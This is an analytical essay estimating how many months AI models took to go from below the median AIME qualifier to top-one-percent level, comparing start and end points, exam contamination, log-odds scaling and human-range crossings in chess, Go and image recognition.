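The median qualifier solved five problems on each AIME 2024 paper. The cut-off for the top one percent that year isn't public, but it was about 13 in 2023 and 12.7 in 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 14.5 out of 15, clearly above the cut-off. The table gives the number of months from three possible starting points to o3.

| Start | To o3's announcement (20 December 2024) | To o3's release (16 April 2025) |
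|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (14 March 2023) | 21.3 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4o (13 May 2024) | 7.3 | 11.1 |
| o1-preview (12 September 2024) | 3.3 | 7.1 |

GPT-4o is a better starting point for measuring the crossing than GPT-4 or o1-preview, since it was the last of OpenAI's main models to score below the median. Starting from GPT-4 adds fourteen months in which scores barely moved, and GPT-4 has no AIME score of its own. Starting from o1-preview, the first of those models to score above the median, leaves out part of the increase because it already solved 6.7 problems.

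The length of the crossing depends as much on which result is taken as the finish. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, it also reported that o1 had scored 13.9 when a learned scorer ranked 1,000 attempts at each problem. If that result counts, the best score reached the top one percent 4.0 months after GPT-4o, on the same day that o1-preview passed the median.

A lower threshold gives the same date. In 2026 the MAA invited about the top 11% of AIME participants to the olympiads. On the 2010 AIME II, a student needed 10 or 11 correct answers to be in the top 11%. o1 averaged 11.1 with one attempt per problem.

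The crossing ends later if a model must reach the top one percent in a single attempt. o3's announced score most likely came from a majority vote, and o1 pro mode's 12.9 in December 2024 was too close to the threshold to tell whether it had crossed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.8 with one answer per problem when it came out on 25 March 2025, 10.4 months after GPT-4o.

Every count is nearly four months longer if it ends at o3's release rather than its announcement. The announcement date is better for judging when AI could first do something, and the release date is better for judging when other people could use the model and check the claim. The released o3 was also a different version from the one OpenAI had announced, though it still scored 13.3 on AIME 2025.

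### Unseen exams and a stricter test

All the AIME 2024 results came from an exam that was already public. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, before the AIME 2025 problems were published, and the model reached the level of the top one percent on that exam. GPT-4o, released 8.6 months before o3-mini, scored 1.8 out of 15 on the same exam.

However, o3-mini led the top one percent by only 2.3 percentage points, with an error bar of 6.1. A stricter definition would require the lead to exceed the error bar. Balunovic and colleagues report scores and error bars for AIME 2025, which can be used to check whether later models meet this definition.

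| Model | AIME 2025 | Error bar | Lead over top 1% (84.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 86.7% | ±6.1 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | ±5.9 | 3.1 |
| o3 | 89.2% | ±5.6 | 4.8 |
| o4-mini | 91.7% | ±4.9 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | ±3.9 | 10.6 |

o4-mini passes, 11.1 months after GPT-4o, but OpenAI released it two months after the exam. The strictest definition requires both a clear lead and an unseen exam, and the next unseen exam was AIME 2026. MAA's *2025-26 AIME Thresholds Are Now Available* gives its dates as 5 and 11 February 2026.

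This rules out the highest known score on that exam, GPT-5.5's 97%, because the model came out in April. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is eligible. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists its release date as November 2025. The model scored 93.3% on AIME I, or 14.0 out of 15, according to Wizwand.

Whether that lead is large enough depends on two numbers that are not public, the 2026 cut-off and the number of times the testers ran the exam. Suppose the cut-off was 13, or 86.7%, and the model answered each of the fifteen problems four times. The lead is then 6.7 points, and the error bar is

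$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.933 \times 0.067}{60}} \approx 0.063$$

or 6.3 points, so the model just passes. The real error bar is probably smaller. Another model on the same list scored 92.7%, which is impossible with sixty answers, so the testers probably ran at least some models more than four times. But if the cut-off was 14, Claude Opus 4.5 had no lead at all. The average student score was only 0.1 points higher than on the 2025 AIME I, which makes 13 the more likely cut-off.

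The table collects the versions that start from GPT-4o and use the newer exams.

| Requirement | Model that meets it | Months from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen exam, level with the top 1% | o3-mini, released January 2025 | 8.6 |
| Lead larger than the error bar, exam already public | o4-mini, released April 2025 | 11.1 |
| Unseen exam and lead larger than the error bar | Claude Opus 4.5, released November 2025 | about 18 |
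| The same, counted to the day of the exam | Claude Opus 4.5, tested on the exam of 5 February 2026 | 20.8 |

Much of the time in the last two rows is the wait for a new exam. The AIME takes place once a year, so no model released after February 2025 could pass the strict test until February 2026. GPT-5 was 10.6 points ahead of the top one percent on AIME 2025 and would probably have passed the strict test in August 2025 if there had been an unseen exam then. OpenAI had announced o3 before the 2025 exam, but MathArena could not test it until April. The strict test therefore gives the date when there was good enough evidence of a crossing, and models may have been capable of it much earlier.

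### Measuring the rise in log-odds

Percentages make progress near the top of the scale look small. A model that improves from 50% to 55% gains as many points as one that improves from 90% to 95%, but the second halves its errors.

*Performance Trends in AI*, a 2017 blog post, first reported that progress in image recognition was slowing. A correction then pointed out that gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. On a scale based on the logarithm of the error rate, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly linear, with a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived.

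Log-odds stretch both ends of the scale. For a score $p$,

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Raising a score from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to its log-odds, and raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. The table shows the AIME 2024 scores as both percentages and log-odds.

| Model | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain | $-\ln(1-p)$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
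| GPT-4o | 9.3% | | −2.28 | | 0.10 | |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 35.3 | −0.22 | 2.1 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| o1 | 74.4% | 29.8 | 1.07 | 1.3 | 1.36 | 0.8 |
| o3 | 96.7% | 22.3 | 3.38 | 2.3 | 3.41 | 2.0 |

In percentage points, each gain is smaller than the one before. In log-odds, o3's gain over o1 is the largest of the three. On the error scale, that gain is larger than the other two gains combined. So the same four scores can show progress slowing down, holding up or speeding up, depending on the scale.

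The 96.7% score for o3 was probably a majority vote, so it is best compared with the majority-vote scores for GPT-4o (13.4%) and o1 (83.3%). On that basis, the log-odds of the best score rose by 0.87 a month between GPT-4o's release and o1's announcement, and by 0.54 a month from then until o3's announcement. Progress after o1 was still fast, but more than a third slower. Using single-attempt scores for GPT-4o and o1 instead makes the rise look more even, at 0.83 and then 0.71 a month.

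Even that result depends heavily on one problem. o3 got 29 of the 30 right, which gives log-odds of about 3.4. With 28, its log-odds would have been 2.64, and the later rate would have been about 0.3 a month. With all 30, its log-odds would have been infinite. Log-odds remove the compression at the ends of the scale, but they also magnify the effect of luck there. Near the middle, going from 15 to 16 correct answers adds only 0.13.

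Assuming the log-odds of the best score rose steadily between announcements, they also give a rough estimate of when that score passed the median of 5 (log-odds of −0.69) and reached 13 (log-odds of 1.87). Using the majority votes, the best score would have passed the median in late June 2024 and reached 13 about three months later, in late September. No public model had those scores on those dates, so this is only an estimate of the underlying pace.

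There is a theoretical reason to use log-odds. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate missing scores with a standard model from educational testing. It gives each language model an ability $\theta$ and each problem a difficulty $d$ and a sensitivity $\alpha$. The chance $p$ of a correct answer then satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha(\theta - d)$$

On any one problem, equal gains in ability therefore produce equal gains in log-odds. The same is true of a whole exam only if all its problems are equally hard and equally sensitive to ability, but AIME problems get much harder from the first to the fifteenth.

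Suppose half of an exam's problems have difficulty −2 and the other half have difficulty 2, with a sensitivity of 1. A model with ability 0 scores 50%, one with ability 2 scores 74%, and one with ability 4 scores 94%. The two gains in ability are equal, but the first adds 1.05 to the log-odds of the exam score and the second adds 1.69. Progress appears to speed up because the model with ability 0 already solved most of the easy problems but few of the hard ones.

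Real contest problems differ in this way. Epoch AI grouped them by difficulty and found that several models scored above 95% at every level from 2 to 5, while the best score at level 6 was 69%. The overall score near the top of the AIME scale therefore depends mostly on a few hard problems, and the log-odds for the whole exam are only a rough measure of ability.

### A jump or a steady climb

People who followed only public models saw scores jump with o1-preview. Assuming GPT-4 would have solved one AIME 2024 problem in thirty, as GPT-4 Turbo did, the best general-purpose model's log-odds rose by about 1.1 in the fourteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, or 0.08 a month. They rose by 2.1 in the next four months, from GPT-4o to o1-preview, or about 0.5 a month, more than six times as fast.

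Other exams show the same break. Balunovic and colleagues found that models released before September 2024 scored below 10% on the harder HMMT contest of February 2025. GPT-4o scored 5.8% and o1 scored 48.3%. The break has an obvious cause, since o1 was the first model OpenAI released that was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought.

On the other hand, OpenAI's charts show o1's accuracy rising smoothly with the logarithm of compute, both in training and when answering. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also improved gradually over thousands of training steps, from 2.3 to 11.7 problems out of 15 with one attempt at each. If DeepSeek had released a new version every few hours, the public would have seen many small improvements.

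That climb would still have been very fast. R1-Zero's training run took 198 hours, or just over eight days, and its majority-vote score was 13.0 by the end. A rise that is smooth from one training step to the next can still look like a jump when scores are plotted by month. Smooth compute curves don't imply steady progress over time either, because each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute, so the pace depends on how quickly a developer increases compute.

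Release dates also don't show when models improved inside companies. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI published scores for o1-preview and o1 that were 30 points apart. It described o1-preview as an early version, so the two scores probably came from different stages of one project. OpenAI has not said when its internal models passed the median.

The gap between o1 and other public models was also narrower than the GPT-4o score suggests. Qwen2.5-Math, a specialised model that Alibaba published the same month, solved nine of the thirty AIME 2024 problems with one attempt at each. Measured from that score, o1's gain is 1.9 in log-odds instead of 3.3.

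Results from a single tester are easier to compare because they avoid differences in prompts and scoring. Vals AI ran the combined problems of AIME 2024 and 2025 eight times on each of the models below.

| Model | Released | Score | Log-odds | Gain | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 version | 14.0% | −1.82 | | 1,310 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 71.5% | 0.92 | 2.7 | 11,080 |
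| o3 | April 2025 | 85.3% | 1.76 | 0.8 | 7,610 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 93.4% | 2.65 | 0.9 | 10,220 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 96.9% | 3.44 | 0.8 | 11,860 |

The models came out about four months apart. The score gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about three times as large as any later gain, and the later gains were nearly equal.

The last column suggests that the two phases had different causes. o1 used more than eight times as many tokens per problem as GPT-4o, so longer reasoning contributed to the jump. GPT-5.2 used about as many tokens as o1 but made about a ninth as many errors, so most of the later progress must have come from something other than longer reasoning, most likely better training.

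The steady part of the rise is less even than it looks in the table. o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored 86.5% in the same tests, slightly more than o3 did three months later. The AIME 2025 problems were also public before OpenAI released o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, so familiarity with them may have contributed to these models' gains. But this would overturn the pattern only if familiarity accounted for most of the later gains, and models released before AIME 2026 also scored above 90% on that exam.

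### What the range leaves out

At the start of the crossing, GPT-4o solved one or two of the fifteen problems. This was far below the median qualifier but may already have been better than most people would do, since an average adult would probably solve none.

Nobody gives the AIME to a random sample of adults, so there is no way to date when models passed the average person. It could have been before GPT-4. Counting from that point would make the crossing longer than the 7.3 months from GPT-4o to o3's announcement, perhaps by years.

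At the other end, full marks hide differences among the best students and among the best models. MathArena's researchers searched the hardest contests of 2025 for problems that still separated the models, and kept 12 that four leading models had failed on every attempt. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the best score on this set has since reached 80%, while GPT-5.5 scores 97% on the AIME.

The crossing takes longer if its endpoint is set by olympiads, which test a higher level of human ability. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, about 14 months after GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 earned a near-perfect score on the USAMO of 21–22 March 2026, about 22 months after GPT-4o.

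### Chess, Go and image recognition

AI took much longer to cross the human range in most of the games studied by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human. It counts from a 1957 program rated around 800 Elo, a figure taken from a diagram that gives no source, to Rybka, which was rated 2902 in 2006, above the best human. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates more than 30 years for Go, ending in 2017. Summaries from AI Impacts give over 30 years for draughts and about 20 for StarCraft, the latter only to a high professional level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) found that image recognition took only three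 years, from 2012 to 2015, to go from the level of untrained people to that of a trained person. The lower level came from five volunteers, and the upper one from the better of two trained annotators.

These ranges are wider than the one on the AIME, because the games start from beginners and mostly end above the best player in the world. A fairer comparison is the narrower range in chess between an average player and a professional, for which AI Impacts cites ratings of 1500 and 2200. If chess programs had improved at a constant rate from 1957 to 2006, they would have taken about 16 years to cover those 700 points. Even the longest count for the AIME, just over two years from GPT-4 to o3's release, is about an eighth of that.

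The AIME results therefore support the claim that AI can pass quickly through the human range, at least for one difficult task with unusually good data on human performance. Every count that starts from GPT-4o, including the strictest, is under two years. The results are much weaker evidence that AI usually does so, for two reasons.

OpenAI turned to the AIME in 2024 because its models had become too good at the older mathematics tests. Developers tend to choose tests that their current models fail and their next ones might pass, so popular benchmarks will include many fast crossings and are less likely to include tasks on which models have been stuck at a middling human level for ten years. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later project on the same question, ran into a related problem because researchers had tested programs on some tasks only against experts, which makes it hard to tell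 when the programs passed ordinary people.

Second, the AIME suited the new training method well because a program can check the answers. Work whose quality takes months to judge, or on which experts disagree, can't be checked this way, so the speed of the crossing on the AIME is weak evidence of how fast AI will improve at such work.

One explanation for fast crossings is that the human range is narrow compared with the range of possible ability. The AIME can't test this, because a few students reach its maximum score each year. Chess ratings have no maximum, and by 2020 the best program was rated 3558, more than 650 points above Rybka's 2006 rating. Yet programs had taken almost half a century to get from beginner level to Rybka's. The size of the human range alone can't explain why chess took decades and the AIME took months. A new method probably matters more. Image recognition crossed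 its range in the three years after deep learning reached the field, and the AIME crossing began when OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to long chains of thought.
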